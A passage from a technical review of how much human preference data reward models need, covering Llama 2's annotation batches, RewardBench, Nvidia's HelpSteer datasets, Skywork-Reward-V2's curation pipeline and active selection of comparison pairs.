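| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 653 |
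| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 670 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 812 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 1,008 |

The dataset doubled eight times between the first week and the last, including four times in weeks two through four. The last three weeks added 640,000 comparisons, 45% of the total, but less than doubled the dataset.

As the batches came in, the team trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset and plotted their accuracy. Larger models did better with the same amount of data, and more data generally helped. Touvron and colleagues conclude that "the scaling performance has not yet plateaued given the existing volume of data annotation", which they take as a sign that more annotation would improve the models further. In the caption to their plot, they write more cautiously that the models appear not to have saturated.

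This is the best evidence from a major developer that accuracy keeps rising past a million comparisons. However, the team didn't fit a line to the curve, and they give numerical accuracies only for the finished models. Any gain per doubling would have to be estimated by eye from the plot, so none appears here.

The curve in the Llama 2 plot could easily look as if it were still climbing steadily even if it had begun to flatten in the last month. At the Anthropic formula's rate of about one point per doubling of the data, the last three batches together would have added 0.9 points and the final batch 0.3. Meta held out 1,000 test comparisons from each batch. Even if all 14,000 or so were used in one test, the standard error at 63% accuracy would be 0.4 points. Testing successive models on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, but a gain of 0.3 points would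 still be hard to tell from zero.

### What changed besides the amount

A bigger problem is that the later comparisons differed from the earlier ones. Each time the team trained a better version of Llama 2-Chat, they used it to write the responses for the next round of annotation. Both responses in a pair were then likely to be good, so annotators found it harder to choose between them. Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" grew sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Annotators also followed a planned curriculum that moved from simple prompts to harder ones, and the examples nearly doubled in length.

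Accuracy depends heavily on how close the two responses in a pair are. The table shows each final reward model's accuracy on its own kind of comparison.

| Reward model and test | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

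On the closest pairs, both models do little better than chance. If 10% of the helpfulness test set moved from the first column to the fourth, overall accuracy would fall by 2.6 points with no change in the reward model. At one point per doubling, recovering that loss would take more than two doublings of the data. If Meta had tested each model on the newest batch alone, a shift like this could have hidden a real improvement.

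The team in fact pooled the held-out comparisons from all the batches, and the plot probably uses this pooled set. If so, the distortion is in the opposite direction. A reward model trained on the first three batches is then tested on a set in which 11 of every 14 pairs come from later batches, with newer responses and harder prompts. Each batch added to the training data makes another fourteenth of the test set similar in style to what the model was trained on. Accuracy could rise for that reason even if the number of comparisons made no difference.

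Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses from a newer chat model, so they gathered fresh comparisons with the latest version before each new round of tuning. They collected data every week partly to replace comparisons that had gone out of date. Some of the improvement in their curve therefore comes from fresher data rather than a larger dataset.

Meta could have separated the effects of quantity and freshness with the data it already had. To measure quantity, it could have trained reward models on random halves, quarters and eighths of the full 1.4 million comparisons and tested them all on one fixed set. To measure freshness, it could have compared a model trained on 200,000 comparisons from the early weeks with one trained on 200,000 from the last week. A team should keep every comparison and buy more if quantity matters most. If freshness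 matters most, it needs a steady supply of new comparisons but might lose little by discarding old ones.

Meta's results on other people's data weakly suggest that quantity alone was not enough. The final helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues' formula gives about the same figure for a large reward model trained on only 80,000 comparisons of that kind, and 76% for one trained on 1.4 million. Meta's mixture included some of Anthropic's data, though not necessarily all of it, and the test sets may differ, so the match could be partly a coincidence. But it is what one would expect if a million comparisons between Llama responses taught the model little about choosing between Anthropic's.

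Meta's own response pairs are probably harder to judge than Anthropic's, which would explain why the reward model scored only 63.2% after training on more than a million comparisons. GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's data, scored 58.6% on the same helpfulness test when prompted to choose the better response.

### Getting more from the labels Meta already had

Touvron and colleagues also improved their reward models without new comparisons. The usual loss treats a strong preference and a slight one alike. They added a margin m, which depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner:

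L = −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − m)

In the larger of the two versions Llama 2 tests, the margin m is 3 for significantly better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for the closest pairs. Suppose the model scores the winner of a "significantly better" pair one point above the loser. The ordinary loss is 0.31, but the margin raises it to 2.13, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

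Average accuracy on helpfulness rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with a smaller one and 62.9% with the larger one. Most of the gain came on clear pairs, where the larger margin added 1.6 points, though it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the closest pairs. Touvron and colleagues consider the clear pairs the most important for improving the chat model, so the average may understate the margin's value.

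For safety, the Llama 2 team trained the reward model to recognize unsafe responses as well as rank them, using a label that annotators recorded with each comparison. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 64.5%, and the share of unsafe responses the model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Nakano and colleagues had tried something similar with the extra labels on their web answers and found no significant gain, so the benefit evidently depends on what the extra label records.

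These are small gains from single experiments, and some of the difference may be chance. Still, half a point is about what the Anthropic formula would predict from adding 560,000 comparisons to Meta's 1.4 million. A team whose curve is still rising can expect more comparisons to help, but it may also be able to learn more from the ones it already has.

### What developers have disclosed since

Data from later models could show whether the curve continues, but their developers have published little of it. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI companies to describe their training data, including the number and types of data points. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that Anthropic and its peers are not taking the law seriously.

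The figures companies do give are very coarse. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* puts its datasets at 4 to 5 petabytes in total, with "thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples" used from each. The top of that range is about a hundred times the bottom, or nearly seven doublings. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from human trainers as a source and gives the size of its datasets as trillions of tokens. A collection of comparisons would hardly change such a figure. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, counting both responses in each pair, come to roughly 1.5 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of one trillion.

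## The case that a small, well-made dataset is enough

In October 2024, the top reward model on RewardBench, the standard public test at the time, had been trained on 6,766 comparisons. Meta had collected more than 200 times as many for Llama 2. Results like this persuade some researchers that a preference dataset's content matters more than its size. They think a few thousand comparisons are enough if the labels are reliable and the prompts resemble those the reward model will be used on. By 2026 the idea was familiar enough that *CodeScaler* (2026), a paper on reward models for programming, cited it as background before introducing its own dataset, built from 24,000 problems with verified tests.

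### Four public datasets at growing sizes

The most systematic support comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained reward models on increasingly large portions of four public datasets, which range from about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. HH-RLHF contains crowdworker comparisons released by Anthropic, the LMSYS dataset contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and SafeRLHF, from Peking University, is about safety. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than a person chose the better response. They started with OPT with 350 million parameters, TinyLlama with 1 billion, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion.

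On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy rose with more data. SafeRLHF gave the largest gains, 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the data depending on the model, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 in the studies of 2020 to 2022. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. Llama 2-Chat's training data already included part of HH-RLHF, which could explain a flat curve on that dataset, but the pattern also appeared on datasets released after the model.

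Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needs to reach 95% of the accuracy it gets from the full dataset. Models needed only 10% to 25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, depending on the model, but at least half of those in SafeRLHF. They needed a smaller share of the LMSYS dataset, which is about the same size as SafeRLHF, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much the full dataset adds over the first 10% to 25%.

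The HH-RLHF result is weaker evidence against large datasets than it sounds. If the full dataset gives 72% accuracy, random guessing would reach 69% of that, and a model at 95% of it would score 68.4%, with 3.6 points left to gain. By the Anthropic formula, a model trained on a tenth of the pairs would score 3.5 points below the full-data model, just above the 95% mark. A perfectly log-linear curve can therefore look nearly saturated at 10% of the data.

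The results on RewardBench are harder to explain for those who think more data is needed. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, in four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety pairs a response that refuses an unsafe request with one that complies, and Reasoning pairs correct and incorrect answers in math and programming. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

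For Llama 2-Chat, more training data often left these scores unchanged and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more. At every size, UltraFeedback was best on Chat, HH-RLHF on Reasoning and SafeRLHF on Safety. Shen and colleagues also report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They don't name the category, but it cannot be Reasoning, where HH-RLHF always led. If it was Safety, the result is less surprising, since about three quarters of HH-RLHF is about helpfulness. It would then support Shen and colleagues' conclusion in favor of buying relevant data, but it wouldn't show that the 10,000 examples were better made.

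They also tested whether a model learns more from pairs of very different responses than from random pairs. With the same number of pairs, dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones.

### How Nvidia made ten thousand pairs

Shen and colleagues compared existing datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a small one that researchers at Nvidia built with unusual care. They took most of their prompts from ShareGPT, where people post their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from each. For each prompt, they collected two responses from different sources, mostly Nvidia's own models.

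About 1,000 annotators rated each response in a pair from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if those still differed by more than two points. People reviewed every annotation at least twice, and the vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. These steps discarded about half the annotations and left 10,681 pairs.

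Agreement on helpfulness, measured with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Some of that rise comes from keeping only the three closest ratings out of five, which increases agreement even if the ratings are no better.

Nvidia's dataset contains few pairs but took a lot of human work. It has three ratings for each of 21,362 responses, or about 64,000 ratings. If those are half of what annotators produced, the team collected about 128,000. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers also judged roughly 128,000 responses, two for each comparison, so Nvidia used a similar number of judgments for far fewer pairs.

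The team trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on its own dataset and on each of the others to compare them. The last column gives accuracy on an optional part of RewardBench that draws on the test sets of older preference datasets and doesn't count toward the overall score.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 66.5% |
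| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 67.7% |

A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored almost 15 points higher on RewardBench than one trained on HH-RLHF, with less than a tenth as many pairs. The comparison slightly favors HelpSteer2, because the team combined the five predicted ratings using weights it apparently chose to maximize the RewardBench score. But for a larger model, using only the helpfulness rating lowered the score by just one point, so tuning the weights can't account for much of the lead.

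It is less clear that careful labeling helps. HelpSteer2 differs from Anthropic's data in more than its labeling. Its prompts are different, and most of its responses come from stronger models than the 2021 and 2022 models behind Anthropic's comparisons. The original HelpSteer is a closer match, since Nvidia made it with a similar rating scheme but only one annotator per response. It did worst of the four datasets, but all its responses came from a single model and all its prompts from business tasks, which could also explain the result. A clean test would train one reward model on a single label for each HelpSteer2 pair and another on the combined labels. Shen and colleagues found that reward models tolerate many flipped labels, which suggests that the difference between the two might be modest.

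A few months later, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the model with 6,766 comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They used direct comparisons that annotators had made alongside the ratings, on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. They again kept the three closest judgments for each pair, then removed the 10% of pairs on which those judgments differed too much and the 22% on which they averaged out to no preference.

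They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on what remained. The ordinary loss gave 91.5% on RewardBench. A new version multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, m:

L = −m · ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

With m equal to 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", the loss counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times. This raised the score to 92.7%. Starting from a model already trained to predict the helpfulness ratings raised it to 93.7%, and a final adjustment called ExPO raised it to 94.1%, the best of more than 140 models on October 1, 2024. Together, the three changes added 2.6 points using the same annotated pairs.

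### After RewardBench

A score of 94.1% on RewardBench is now weak evidence that a reward model is good. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped using the benchmark when they tested Nvidia's next dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. In the benchmark's math problems, right answers tend to appear in a box and wrong ones under a heading, so a model can pick the right answer by its format. GPT-4 decided some of the labels in the Chat-Hard category, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. The best models had also passed 95%, leaving little room to improve.

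Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. On most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark.

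*Skywork-Reward-V2* lists the HelpSteer2-Preference model at 93.9% on the first benchmark and 76.7% on the second. Much of that drop could come from the format, because a model that wins each comparison 93.9% of the time would beat three rivals only 83% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The 76.7% was still close to 77.2%, the best score that Malik and colleagues found in mid-2025. By July 2025 Skywork reported 84.1% for a much smaller model trained on 26 million curated pairs, so the small human-labeled set no longer led.

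HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples, and specialists labeled the science, programming and multilingual parts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on various parts of it and on the older dataset, then evaluated the resulting models on two harder tests. RM-Bench adds small errors to good answers and varies the style, while JudgeBench measures how well a model identifies the correct answer in a pair. The sample counts include tied pairs, which the team dropped before training.

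| Training data | Samples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and math only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Everything in HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

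Training on fewer than 5,000 science and math samples worked as well as training on the whole dataset, which is eight times larger. Adding the multilingual samples to the English ones lowered the scores on both tests, so accuracy did not always rise with the number of comparisons. But the three English parts together beat each of them alone on both tests, so adding data did help when the parts complemented one another. Malik and colleagues similarly found that training on two public mixtures together gave better average scores than training on either alone, for every base model they tried. In both cases the larger dataset was also more varied, so it is hard to tell whether size or variety mattered.

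The model trained on 8,063 multilingual samples did well on RM-Bench because it was less biased toward long answers than the model trained on 32,413 English samples. Reward models often prefer longer answers, and RM-Bench tests for this by making some of the wrong answers longer. When both answers were short, the two models were about equally accurate, at 84.7% for the multilingual model and 84.6% for the English one. When the wrong answer was longer, the multilingual model's accuracy fell to 78.3% and the English model's to 59.8%.

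### Keeping only the clear pairs

A developer could also make a small, clean dataset by cutting down a large one. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tried this with about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model on all the pairs and computed each pair's preference difference, the gap between the scores the model gave its two responses. They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps, keeping between 40% and 90% of the data, and compared them with models trained on random subsets.

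Their reasoning starts from the fact that most pairs have a single label. Suppose a share p of people would prefer the response that won. An ideal loss would count that response's win with weight p and the other's with weight 1 − p, but a single label gives the winner all the weight. If Δ is the score gap, the resulting error in the loss has size (1 − p)·|Δ|. Averaging its square over the dataset, Lin and colleagues get

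[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] · E(Δ²)

and conclude that the best pairs have a p that is high and varies little. The formula treats p and Δ as independent, however, while in the Bradley–Terry model p is simply σ(Δ). On a pair with no gap the error is zero, although such a pair is as unclear as it can be. The derivation is therefore a weak argument for filtering, and the experiments have to carry the case.

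The gap seems to identify clear pairs. When GPT-4 judged 512 pairs twelve times each, it agreed with the human label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than half in the fifth with the smallest. Lin and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the ones people had preferred in HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each policy won, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

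| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Choosing the best of several subset sizes after seeing the results inflates the scores of both kinds of subset. Even so, filtering beat training on all the data by 5 to 11 points, which is more than the standard error of about 2 points on 512 prompts.

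Pairwise accuracy, however, barely changed. The test set had 1,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. Discarding 60% of the data undoes about 1.3 doublings, which by the Anthropic formula would also lower accuracy by about 1.4 points, so the test could easily have missed a loss of that size. Filtering did raise what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the human's choice. But a model trained only on clear pairs becomes more confident, which raises this average if the model is usually right, even if it is right no more often than before.

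This method also doesn't save any labeling. Lin and colleagues needed labels for all 120,000 pairs before they could tell which to discard. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping doubtful labels generally made their reward models less accurate. In a simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reward models did worse as the share of comparisons that were near coin tosses grew, which favors clear pairs. But the simulation kept the number of comparisons fixed, whereas filtering makes the dataset smaller.

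### How much the base model already knew

A skeptic could still doubt that a few thousand comparisons produced these benchmark scores. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scores 84.0% on RewardBench when asked which response is better. Training it on the 6,766 comparisons with the ordinary loss raised that to 91.5%, so the original model could already supply 34 of the 41.5 points above chance. The small dataset also added to a great deal of human feedback that the model had learned from before Nvidia used it. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that Meta reported using 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modeling in Llama 3.

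Better base models also raise scores without any new comparisons. On RM-Bench, the original HelpSteer2-Preference model scored 70.7%. When Nvidia trained the newer Llama 3.3 on the same comparisons, with a somewhat different recipe, it scored 77.3%. Malik and colleagues found that the base model mattered far more than the choice of training data on math, where reward models built on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters beat ones built on Llama with 70 billion.

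This explains why few comparisons can be enough, but not why some datasets work so much better than others on the same base model. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF score is lower than the 76.0% that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 achieves by prompting alone. A developer today can also start from a strong model, so it needs to know how much the next comparison would improve that model. Shen and colleagues saw smaller gains per doubling in their 7-billion-parameter models, which suggests that the next comparison adds less than it once did.

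### A flat benchmark and a rising curve

The stronger reply is that the studies used different tests. Almost all the evidence for small datasets comes from public benchmarks, while the learning curves of 2020 to 2022 measured accuracy on new pairs from the same source as the training data. Shen and colleagues measured both. As they added comparisons from one source, their reward models improved on held-out pairs from that source, but their RewardBench scores stayed flat or fell.

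The last column of the HelpSteer2 table covers older test sets, which include some of Anthropic's own comparisons. There, HH-RLHF gave the best result of the four datasets and HelpSteer2 the worst. The differences are only a couple of points, but the ranking from the main benchmark did not hold on these test sets.

A company that trains its assistant on its own users' requests, with responses from its own models, should therefore worry little about a flat RewardBench curve. It should evaluate its reward model on held-out comparisons of those responses. The benchmark results are more relevant to a team that wants one reward model for many purposes, and they suggest that money is better spent on new kinds of prompts than on more prompts of the same kinds.

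Comparing HelpSteer2 with HH-RLHF cannot show what more data of equal quality would add. For that, researchers have to train on random portions of a single dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) does so with OPT-125M, a very small model, and reports average accuracy against human labels:

| Share of the dataset | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
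| Accuracy | 60.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% |

The paper describes this as diminishing returns and settles on 30% as the best value. But going from 10% to 20% of the data adds 2.7 points, and going from 20% to 40% adds 2.5, so the gain per doubling hardly shrinks at first. Only the last step breaks this pattern, and it covers just a third of a doubling. At the earlier rate it would have added 0.8 points, but accuracy fell by 0.7. The drop could be the start of a plateau or an unlucky run, and training on the other half of the dataset would help show which.

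Other recent work also finds gains from more data when the source stays the same. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which predicts the preferences of individual users, reports that its reward functions improve with more data and with larger networks. The gold-model experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which controls label quality most tightly, found gains too. But each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the larger training sets were also more varied, ranging from two prompts in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest.

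## The case that most human labels can be replaced or better chosen

A learning curve usually shows how much a reward model improves when people label more pairs picked at random. On the third view of preference data, few teams should buy labels this way. Language models can judge many pairs about as well as a crowdworker, and the reward model already predicts many others correctly, so paying a person to label those pairs adds little. A team should save its human labels for pairs that machines get wrong and for examples that machine judges can learn from.

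### From a human-verified seed to 26 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes an attempt to do this on a large scale. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs included prompts or responses written by language models. The pairs already had labels, but many were unreliable, and the team could not pay people to check them all.

The team started with 80,000 pairs from one of its earlier datasets. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the kind of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge the pair. Human annotators used the notes to decide which response was better. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and could ask a language model to run code, but they made the final decision. The team discarded pairs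 that the annotators could not decide.

In each of the next eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on machine-labeled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. The team then searched the unverified pairs for ones similar to those that were difficult for the model. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, for each pair it got right, where p is the probability the model gave to the response that people had preferred. For a pair the model got right, that meant four similar pairs if p was 55% and one if p was 95%.

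Several language models then labeled the retrieved pairs. Their instructions included up to eight similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The team combined each model's repeated answers, then combined the results across models.

This stage produced about a million pairs. People verified fewer than 500,000 of them, and probably far fewer, because the annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or between 78,000 and 117,000 in total.

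The second stage needed no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone and used it to check the labels on the remaining tens of millions. A pair could stay if its label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new notes or labels. The final dataset had 26 million pairs.

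A filter like this could reinforce the reward models' own mistakes, so the team had people check a sample. These people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept, compared with 71% when two older reward models did the filtering. For labels the filter marked for reversal, they agreed with the change 92% of the time, compared with 60% for the older models. The human-verified pairs evidently made the filter much better. But at 86% agreement, people would still disagree with about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels.

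### What the human labels added

The team tested the process on an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the dataset. The table shows average benchmark scores as data accumulated over the eight rounds. In the "reversed" columns, the team kept the rejected pairs and swapped their labels. In the machine-only columns, a reward model and language models filtered the pairs without human examples.

| Round | No filtering | Human-guided filtering | Human-guided, with reversed pairs | Machine-only filtering | Machine-only, with reversed pairs |
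|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Adding more data without filtering it helped little. It raised the score by 2.2 points over the eight rounds, and a further 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage left the reward model no better than the one trained on the seed data. Machine filtering helped somewhat, and human guidance added another 4.8 points by the last round. Human guidance may have contributed more than that, because the reward model used in the machine-only test seems to have come from the human-guided process.

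Reversing the rejected labels added 4.0 points with human guidance and only 0.3 without it. A mistaken reversal turns a good label into a bad one, so reversing labels is worthwhile only if the filter is accurate.

In a smaller experiment on the first round, the gain depended on the kind of human help. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and giving them similar human-labeled pairs as examples raised it by another 0.9. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The team then compared three annotation methods. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, as in most of the earlier projects, raised the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had the machine-written notes raised it by 1.1, and those who followed the full protocol, which included search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models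 trained on those sets before annotation already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance.

This is good evidence that one more ordinary human label adds little. But the best results came from people who had machine help, so the evidence that machines can replace people is weak.

The team also had different labelers redo the human-verified pairs and measured how often they matched the original verdicts. Language models alone matched on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People without tools matched on 81% and 76%, and language models guided by similar human-labeled pairs matched on 93% and 84%. This test favors the guided models, because the original annotators had also used language models and had labeled the examples that guided them. People's advantage over unguided models was larger on subjective pairs than on objective ones.

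Machine labels also have errors that collecting more labels will not remove. If crowdworkers make unrelated mistakes, a reward model trained on enough of their labels can average the mistakes out. But a judge model that favors longer answers does so in every batch, and the reward model learns to favor them too. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that response order, style and the wording of the instructions sway language-model judges, and that the judges' preferences can be circular. *Skywork-Reward-V2* randomized the order and combined several models, but still found strong biases that differed between models.

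Better judges may have reduced the need for human labels. When the team combined all its language models into a single judge, including stronger ones from the later rounds, it averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as the reward model trained on 26 million pairs. The combined judge scored much higher than the reward model on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct (87.8% against 80.0%), and slightly lower on votes from Chatbot Arena (75.7% against 77.3%). These models date from 2025 or earlier, so a team using current ones might find fewer pairs that need a person.

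### Whose preferences the benchmarks measure

Nearly all these gains are on public benchmarks, which can again be a poor guide to accuracy on a developer's own comparisons. In the team's tests of existing datasets, a reward model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes predicted other votes from that site with 69.4% accuracy, while one trained on almost all the popular public datasets together reached 65.5%. Yet the pooled data gave the better average over seven benchmarks, 68.9 against 61.7, so a developer serving Chatbot Arena's visitors would have chosen the wrong dataset by relying on that average.

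The finished reward model scored 77.3% on the same votes, so curated public data can fit a particular group well, although the model's source data probably included votes from the site. The model also agreed with people on 81.2% of the team's own held-out comparisons, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. But those annotators worked for the team that built the dataset, and its protocol told them which qualities to look for. The team acknowledges that this makes labels more consistent but risks missing minority preferences.

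A team can also weight public pairs to suit its target. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that this works for reward models on real human preferences. The team would still need some comparisons from its own annotators to define the target, but it might need many fewer than for training.

### Sending some pairs to people and the rest to machines

The simplest way to divide the work is to have a model label every pair and people relabel the ones it most likely got wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) did this in rounds, starting from GPT-4o's labels, and the early rounds raised accuracy the most. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labeled 6% of the pairs. On the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labeled 7%.

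The 6% appears to be a share of the full dataset, but the best results came from using only a quarter of that dataset, so people would have labeled about 24% of the pairs used. For the same number of human labels, using half or a quarter of the data gave better results than using all of it. The extra machine-labeled pairs therefore seem to have made the results worse, so adding more of them may not always help.

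The 89.6% accuracy is also far above the roughly 72% that earlier reward models reached on Anthropic's comparisons. The test labels in *RLTHF* are probably cleaner than the crowdworkers' original choices, so we can't treat the 15-point gain as equal to 15 points on the earlier learning curves.

The reward model can supply extra labels. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), a model trained on a small labeled set predicts labels for other pairs. Its most confident predictions join the training data, and the cycle repeats. The resulting models performed nearly as well as ones trained on the same amount of fully labeled data. Confident predictions are the safest to accept without a human check, but the model learns the least from them. Active selection has people label the pairs the model is least confident about.

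### Why a pair at 55% teaches more than one at 95%

Suppose a reward model predicts with 95% probability that people will choose response A over response B, and that its probabilities are accurate. If a person labels 100 such pairs, about 95 of the labels will match the model's prediction. If the predicted probability is 55% instead, about 45 of the labels will contradict the prediction.

The training loss reflects this difference, because a surprising label corrects the scores more. On a 95% pair, the slope of the loss has size 0.05 if the person chooses A and 0.95 if the person chooses B, so its size averages 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. On a 55% pair, it averages 0.495, about five times as much. A label provides at most 0.29 bits of information on the first pair and at most 0.99 bits on the second.

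That is only an upper limit, because a model may predict 55% either because it hasn't learned which response is better or because it has learned that people are split. On the wedding-dress pair, seven labelers split four to three, so a model that predicts 57% is already right, and an eighth label would teach it almost nothing.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by training many versions of the reward model and checking whether they disagree. The figures in the table are invented. The last two columns show the average prediction after one label, weighting each version by the probability it gave that label.

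| Versions' predictions for A | Average | Variance | After a label for A | After a label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 92%, half 98% | 95% | 0.0009 | 95.1% | 93.2% |
| All 55% | 55% | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| Half 15%, half 95% | 55% | 0.16 | 84% | 19% |

Choosing pairs by how close they are to 50% would treat the last two rows as equally useful, but the label changes something only in the last row. Choosing by variance selects that row and avoids spending money on pairs on which people simply disagree.

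### A tenfold saving with a simulated annotator

Dwaracherla and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind by Asghari, Chute and colleagues, says that the earlier work improved reward models significantly but kept the policy fixed. It puts the savings from active selection in previous research at two to five times.

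In the new experiment, Asghari and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model together, both based on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, enough to form 120 pairs. The reward model had 100 small extra scoring networks on top of the shared language model, and the algorithm chose the pair on which these networks' predictions varied most. It updated both models after every 64 choices. The extra networks added well under 5% to the parameter count, so the algorithm could measure disagreement without 100 full reward models.

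One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Some of the benefit of selection therefore comes from not asking people to choose between near-duplicates. That may not be the main benefit, since Shen and colleagues found that picking dissimilar pairs made little difference to larger reward models.

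The new algorithm used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result of an ordinary offline process that used 200,000. The result was measured by how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the original model, not by pairwise accuracy. Choosing pairs by variance worked better than choosing them at random in an online version, but it explains only part of the tenfold reduction. The new algorithm also kept collecting pairs from the latest policy, while the offline process collected them all from the original one. In addition, the team changed how the policy learned, to stop it from collapsing partway through training.

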